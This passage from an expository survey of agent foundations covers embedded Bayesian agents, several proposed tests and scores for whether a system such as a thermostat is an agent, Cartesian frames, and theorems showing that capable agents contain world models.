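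If the agent were certain of its next action, the environment model would divide 0 by 0 when conditioning on any other action. The paper therefore requires the agent to give every action nonzero probability after every history. Including one universe in which the agent acts at random is enough to meet this requirement. For each action, the agent asks which universe it is probably in if it takes that action. Unlike a functional agent, it doesn't need to imagine its own program returning something it doesn't return.

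This method leads to cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. In each round, both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent cares only about the current round. An agent gets 1 more by defecting if its opponent is unrelated, but 1 less if its opponent is a copy, which will do the same thing. The agents should therefore cooperate once they think the opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

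Suppose each agent starts with a probability of 0.1 that its opponent is a copy, and that an unrelated opponent would defect half the time in the early rounds. A copy defects whenever the agent does, so each early round of mutual defection halves the odds that the opponent is unrelated.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that the opponent is a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | Defect |
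| 1 | 0.18 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.47 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.64 | Cooperate |

Both agents cooperate in every round from the fifth onward. This outcome depends on the prior. The agents defect forever if they initially consider it too unlikely that their opponent is a copy and too plausible that an unrelated opponent would defect permanently.

The paper argues that a preference for simple hypotheses makes copies of an agent more plausible than different agents. If a program for one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two different agents of that length takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies takes little more than 1,000. The paper proves that under a prior based on program length, an agent and its environment are never independent, whichever universal machine is used to measure the length. It also shows that the dependence can be arbitrarily strong. This doesn't guarantee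 cooperation, because the choice of machine still affects how strong the dependence is in any particular case.

A second group of results shows that an agent's predictions of its own behaviour and everyone else's converge to the truth if the true universe, including the agent itself, is among its hypotheses. The paper meets this condition with either a reflective oracle or a new device called a reflective universal inductor, which it proves exists. The inductor predicts universes whose inhabitants can consult its predictions. Groups of these agents then approach a state in which each agent's decision function is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs match what happens.

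The agent's beliefs may still be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. The paper proves that for any deterministic decision function, in any environment, some beliefs make that function the best response. An agent with such beliefs takes any departure from its usual behaviour as a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards, so it never departs from that behaviour and never discovers its mistake. This generalizes Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic ray example. Giving every action a small probability removes the division by zero, but the absurd expectations remain.

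The theory also leaves out much of what Orseau and Ring wanted to include. Its agents exchange actions and observations with the rest of the universe, and they choose as if their complete history were always available, so nothing in the environment can edit their memory. How such an agent could safely change its own goals or decision procedure remains an open problem. The agents are also uncomputable, and their predictions of one another are consistent only if they all consult the same oracle. The paper acknowledges that this builds in some of the consistency beforehand.

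### Utility that attaches to computations

Joint AIXI, Self-AIXI and the embedded Bayesian agents all value rewards that reach them through their observations. In Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021), an embedded agent's utility function instead takes as input which computations the universe runs and what they output. An agent that wants a certain mind to exist can then value that mind equally in a brain or in a computer, and doesn't have to revise its goals when it learns new physics. The agent also locates itself by finding where the universe runs the agent's program.

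The theory needs a rule for deciding which computations a physical system runs, a question that MacAskill thought had no determinate answer. Roughly, Kosoy counts a computation as running if the physical state would have been different if the computation's output had been different. A common objection is that the original version restricts the utility function so that the agent can't treat running a computation as worse than not running it. The agent therefore could not prefer an empty universe to one that contains only a mind in agony. Wyeth and Hutter class the theory among the more extreme departures from AIXI and leave it out of their analysis.

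## Whether a thermostat is an agent

A thermostat switches a heater on when the air at its sensor is colder than a chosen temperature, and off when the air is warmer. It has two observations and two actions, so it has four possible decision functions, as the level-crossing keeper does. People readily say that a thermostat is trying to keep a room warm, but few would call it an agent, which makes it a good test case for definitions of agency.

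Xu and Hubinger describe the thermostat in four ways, depending on what it might value.

| It values | Description | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Environment states | It wants the room to stay at 20 °C | Strained |
| Observations | It wants its sensor to read 20 °C | Simple |
| Internal states | It wants to be in the state that a reading of 20 °C produces | Equally simple |
| Internal states and actions | It wants to heat when in its "cold" state and to stop when in its "warm" state | Strained |

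The first description is strained because only the air immediately around the sensor affects what the thermostat does. The second and third fit equally well because the sensor's readings and the thermostat's internal states correspond one to one.

A thermostat with an ice pack on its sensor will heat a room that is already hot. This doesn't rule out that the thermostat values the room's temperature, since an agent that did, and didn't know that its sensor could give a misleading reading, would do the same.

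Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their decision function if their actions had different effects. A thermostat alone does not meet this definition. If an engineer modified the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, making the room colder. But a designer who had known about the modification would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that designed it adapt as a whole and together count as an agent.

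By the same reasoning, a reinforcement learning training process counts as an agent, because it would produce different behaviour if actions had different effects. Once training stops and the decision function no longer changes, the finished system generally does not count as one. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they think that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them. People count as agents without considering how they were created, because they would act differently if told that the heater now cools.

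### What behaviour can rule out

Agents commonly fit several descriptions, as the thermostat does. We can write any agent's behaviour as a list of the actions it takes for each observation and internal state, and we can usually construct utility functions of many types that fit the list.

Xu and Hubinger illustrate this with Alice, who refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. She seems to value the state of the world, but someone who valued only observations would also refuse if they intensely disliked observing themselves enter the simulation. Alice also avoids mood-altering drugs, as would someone who valued only internal states and disliked the state of having decided to take them. She would give her life for someone she loves, and so would a person who valued pairs of internal states and actions, if they assigned enormous utility to saving a loved one they believed to be in danger.

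Xu and Hubinger nevertheless think that behaviour rules out a type in a few cases:

- The environment is a single switch, which the agent can flip or leave alone. If it flips the switch at every step, it does not value only environment states, because it would then leave the switch in the better position.
- An agent that takes different actions at different times does not value only its actions, provided the same actions are always available. It would otherwise keep repeating the best one.
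- An agent that could leave itself unchanged, but goes round a cycle of internal states, does not value only its internal states. If it repeats a cycle of pairs of internal states and actions, it does not value only those two kinds of thing, separately or together.

By the second of these rules, the thermostat does not value only its actions, since it switches the heater both on and off.

A commenter on their post objected that all behaviour is optimal under a utility function that assigns 0 to everything. If both positions of the switch are worth 0, flipping it forever is as good as anything else. The commenter added that we could start to rule out types if we knew all the decision functions that are optimal for the agent, not just what it did on one occasion.

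Xu and Hubinger accepted this and proposed the extra assumption that no two courses of events have the same utility. They think this assumption is plausible for a complex utility function over a small set of things, such as actions or observations, but probably not for a simple utility function over states of the world. For example, a paperclip maximiser is indifferent between all universes with the same number of paperclips, so the repaired argument does not apply to it.

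The switch example also assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same over time. Xu and Hubinger allow utility to depend on the step number, and a utility function that favours "on" at odd steps and "off" at even steps would make it optimal to flip the switch at every step.

### The simplest description

If many utility functions fit an agent's behaviour, an observer can pick the simplest. Xu and Hubinger compare this to the way we classify finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if any possible path ends in an accepting state.

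Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts exactly the same strings, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish the two. But the deterministic version may need far more states. To recognise strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1, a nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states and a deterministic one needs 1,024. Xu and Hubinger would call a machine nondeterministic if it is simpler to describe that way.

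Similarly, Xu and Hubinger would say that Alice values environment states, because that description needs no special entries for simulations or drugs. For the thermostat, however, descriptions based on observations and on internal states are tied for simplest. They also don't know which measure of simplicity to use, and only guess that a suitable one exists. Even with such a measure, the simplest description of an agent's behaviour may not match the utility function it computes.

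### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare descriptions in order to decide whether to call a system an agent at all. A device hypothesis specifies directly what the system outputs for each input. An agent hypothesis specifies a goal, and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. Before seeing any behaviour, the observer considers "agent" and "device" equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives

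P(agent given the history) = G / (G + D)

G is the average probability that the agent hypotheses assign to the system's outputs given its inputs, weighted by the hypotheses' priors. D is the same average for the device hypotheses.

The thermostat's four decision functions give four device hypotheses, each with a weight of 1/4. Suppose the observer also considers four equally weighted goals: keeping the room near the chosen temperature, keeping it away from that temperature, making it as hot as possible, and making it as cold as possible. Each goal leads to one decision function. After a working thermostat has responded to a cold reading and a warm one, G and D are both 1/4, so the probability that it is an agent is 1/2. Further observation does not change this, because the two remaining hypotheses make the same predictions. If the observer considered only the first two goals, G would be 1/2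 and the probability would be 2/3.

Orseau and colleagues likewise place the thermostat on a "knife edge" between being described as a device and as an agent, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, since the goal of reaching the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is much easier to describe as an agent. The network plays well without searching ahead, and describing it as a device takes a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while describing it as an agent takes only the short statement that it wants to win at go. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, the network would not be an agent once its training had ended.

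To test the method, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move depended on the previous move and on whatever was in front of the triangle. There are about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules of this kind. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle was trying to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each set of hypotheses assigned to the path, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

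| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the difference of about 6.85 makes "agent" roughly 940 times as probable as "device". The indirect path to the blue balloon also favours "agent", because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. The path that changes direction favours "agent" only if the agent hypotheses allow an occasional change of goal. With a single fixed goal, its score is 92.1 and "device" is more probable. Neither set of hypotheses predicts the random path well, but the method assumes that every system is either an agent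 or a device, so it gives "device" a probability of 92 per cent.

The thermostat illustrates Kenton and colleagues' objection that this method has trouble with systems that have very few possible behaviours. A description of the thermostat's goal is no shorter than a description of its decision function, so whether it counts as an agent depends on which goals the observer thought to include.

The choice of prior is also a problem for complicated systems. If the device hypotheses include every computer program, some of them contain a planner and a goal. A device description is then never much longer than an agent description, because it only has to add the planner. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a prior that penalises programs for running slowly. But agent hypotheses aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, so everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they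 suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. They describe the resulting probability as subjective, and it depends on adjustments like this one.

### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a system a score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. The score is high if assuming that the system is optimising some utility function predicts its behaviour much better than chance.

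To get predictions from a utility function U, they consider every level of skill. For each expected utility that a system could achieve, they take the most random decision function that achieves it. For a single decision, this function has the form

π_β(a given o) = exp(β · E[U given a, o]) / Σ exp(β · E[U given a′, o])

where o is the observation, a is the action, and the sum runs over all possible actions a′. The number β represents skill. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the system chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score of a system with k possible actions is

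MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(a given o) − log(1/k)]

where the average is over what the system actually does. If there are several decisions, their scores add up, and π_β also takes later utility into account.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction uses β = log 2, which also gives an 80 per cent chance of moving towards the cheese. The score is

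0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. The same calculation applies to a thermostat if the utility function favours temperatures near the target and half of the readings are cold.

| Thermostat | Score |
|---|---|
| Always switches correctly | 0.69 |
| Switches correctly 80 per cent of the time | 0.19 |
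| Switches at random | 0 |
| Is stuck on | 0 |
| Always switches the wrong way | 0.69 |

The last row exists because β can be negative, which means a system that makes things as bad as possible also counts as goal-directed. If an engineer turns the heater into a cooler, an ordinary thermostat moves from the first row to the last but keeps the same score. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such systems negative scores instead.

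If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the system's score is its highest score under any function in a chosen class. The stuck thermostat then scores 0.69 if the class includes "the hotter the better". The observer must also choose which variables the utility functions may depend on. If the functions may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend leaving actions out.

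They also prove that an intermediate goal can look just like a final one. Suppose the heater affects the sensor's reading only through the surrounding air temperature. The thermostat's score for that temperature is then at least as high as its score for the reading, even if one thinks of the reading as what it really values. Similarly, a system that pursues a goal for next week through its effects on tomorrow must also appear goal-directed about tomorrow, so an observer need not wait until next week to find evidence of a goal.

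The experiments used a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent walks towards a goal while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. When the agent took a random action 10 per cent of the time, its score for the true reward function was 2.4. The score fell to 0.20 at 50 per cent and 0.003 at 70 per cent. When the utility function was unknown, the score also fell, from 26.1 to 2.9 and then 0.10.

In another experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four.

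| Squares in the goal | Score, reward function known | Score, utility function unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that success is weaker evidence of a goal when the goal is easier to reach. The scores for the known reward function mostly support this, although they rise slightly at four squares. The scores for an unknown utility function stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, as it would if only those squares had value. For the single-square goal, the score for an unknown function should be at least as high as the score for the known one. It is lower, probably because the search doesn't always find the best utility function.

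The results of Kenton and colleagues' algorithms depend on which variables the experimenter represents as mechanisms. The algorithms find an agent if the position of the cheese is a mechanism, but not if it is an ordinary variable that the mouse sees. MacDermott and colleagues consider this distinction arbitrary, and their score, MEG, does not depend on it. But MEG describes behaviour only under the conditions tested. Two nearly identical decision functions can get very different scores if one different action at the start leads them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also measuring the score under interventions, to separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit the behaviour, but they leave this for later work.

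### The choices behind a verdict

Abel and colleagues argue that such disagreements are unavoidable because agency is always relative to a frame. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. To check each of these four conditions, an observer has to make a choice that the system does not determine, and the four choices together make up the frame.

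| Condition | The observer chooses | Two options for a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Where the system ends | Include the heater or leave it out |
| Source of action | Which causal variables to consider | Include the designer's decision or leave it out |
| Goal | Which goals are meaningful | Accept or reject "set the temperature to 20 °C" as the goal of a broken thermostat that always does so |
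| Adaptation | Which changes count | Count any change in output, or only a change in the decision function |

Abel and colleagues support each row with earlier work. For the boundary, they cite a proof that moving the line between a learning system and its environment can change which decision function is optimal. For the source of action, they cite a remark by Kenton and colleagues that their own results depend on the choice of variables. For goals, they cite the old result that a reward function of zero fits all behaviour. For adaptation, they cite a theorem that one can regard every decision function as adaptive or fixed, depending on which changes count.

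They describe their argument as purely philosophical. They do not define a frame mathematically or prove that agency depends on one, though they expect that someone could do both with existing tools. A proof would have to deal with how the four conditions interact. Even if each condition depended on the frame, a system would not be an agent in any frame if no single frame satisfied all four.

Abel and colleagues' examples show that an observer has to choose a frame, but not that every frame is equally good. The researchers call the choices arbitrary, but leave open how to pick a frame. They mention Dennett's view that one should describe a system as an agent when that is useful, which could favour the frame with the best predictions. Once the observer has chosen a frame, whether the system is an agent may be a matter of fact. For example, given Kenton and colleagues' variables, the thermostat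 does not adapt when the heater starts to cool the room.

### Drawing the boundary in a matrix

The boundary is the only part of a frame that already has a detailed mathematical theory. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a Cartesian frame as a matrix. The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the environment's options, and each entry is the resulting world. Here the agent is the thermostat, and the environment contains a unit that may heat or cool.

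| | The unit heats | The unit cools |
|---|---|---|
| **On** | Warmer | Colder |
| **Off** | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Swapping the rows and columns gives another valid frame, in which the unit is the agent and the thermostat is its environment.

| | On | Off |
|---|---|---|
| **The unit heats** | Warmer | Unchanged |
| **The unit cools** | Colder | Unchanged |

The two matrices contain the same worlds and the same function, so the mathematics does not determine which part is the true agent. We can also treat both parts as a single agent. This combined agent has four options and its environment has only one, so the matrix has four rows and a single column. Two of the rows lead to "unchanged". Garrabrant and colleagues treat frames that differ only by duplicate rows or columns as equivalent, which leaves three options: warmer, colder and unchanged. The combined agent can bring about any of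 these worlds, while the thermostat alone cannot make the room warmer if the unit cools.

Their theory also covers agents that lose options by making a commitment, and treats the agent after the commitment as a "subagent" of the agent before it. A designer who has not yet decided how a thermostat should respond to a cold room has both "on" and "off" as rows. The finished thermostat always switches on, so one could argue that it has only one row. On this reading, only the designer has a choice, much as in Kenton and colleagues' account. But the theory assumes that an agent can freely choose among its options. It represents a boundary someone has already drawn and does not test whether the thing inside is an agent.

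### What behaviour does reveal

We often can't tell an agent's utility domain from its behaviour, but we can learn a lot about what the agent knows. *General agents contain world models* proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, we can work out how its environment behaves from its decision function.

A goal in this theorem is a sequence of steps to complete, or a choice between several such sequences. A cleaning robot's goal might be to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, or to do the same with the rooms in the opposite order. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence, which is three in this example. For every goal up to some depth n, where n is greater than 1, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is called the failure rate.

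The theorem has several other conditions. The agent sees the complete state of the environment and does not randomise. It has at least two actions. The environment has finitely many states, each of which the agent can reach from every other, and its probabilities do not change over time. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. One can then calculate an estimate P̂ from the decision function, with an error of at most

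|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 if the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and at most about 0.0105 if it can handle goals of depth 5,001. Even an agent with a high failure rate must contain an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a robot has to switch on a heater ten times, and the heater works 70 per cent of the time. The robot succeeds either by pressing a red button first and then seeing the heater work at most r times, or by pressing a blue button first and then seeing it work more than r times. For r = 6, the blue button is better, with a 65 per cent chance of success. For r = 7, the red button is better, with a 62 per cent chance. By giving the robot this choice for each value of r and seeing where its choice of button changes, the experimenter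 can tell that the heater works about seven times in ten.

A thermostat falls outside the theorem because it can pursue only one simple goal, the temperature on its dial, and does not plan beyond the next reading. The paper also proves that no method can recover even partial information about the probabilities from the decision function of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals. It points out that an older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, shows only that a controller must not randomise, under strong assumptions, and that a controller that always takes the same action would meet this condition. The 1970 theorem is often taken to mean that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it.

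The researchers tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With more training data, the agents could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. The error fell this way even though the theorem's guarantee did not apply, because every agent failed completely at some goals.

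*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments that the agent can see only in part. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half. In the choice between two buttons, for example, an agent that tosses a coin has at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choice reveals nothing about the heater. Cifuentes also shows that the theorem holds for less general agents, because goals that combine only two sequences of steps are enough.

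These theorems prove that an agent's decision function contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. They also don't show what an agent values, because the experimenter supplies every goal. The original paper describes its result as completing a set of three: planning derives a decision function from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a decision function and a world model, and the new method derives a world model from a decision function and goals. Inverse reinforcement learning can help an observer find an unknown goal, but to determine a reward function fully, the observer has to know what the agent would do in several different environments.
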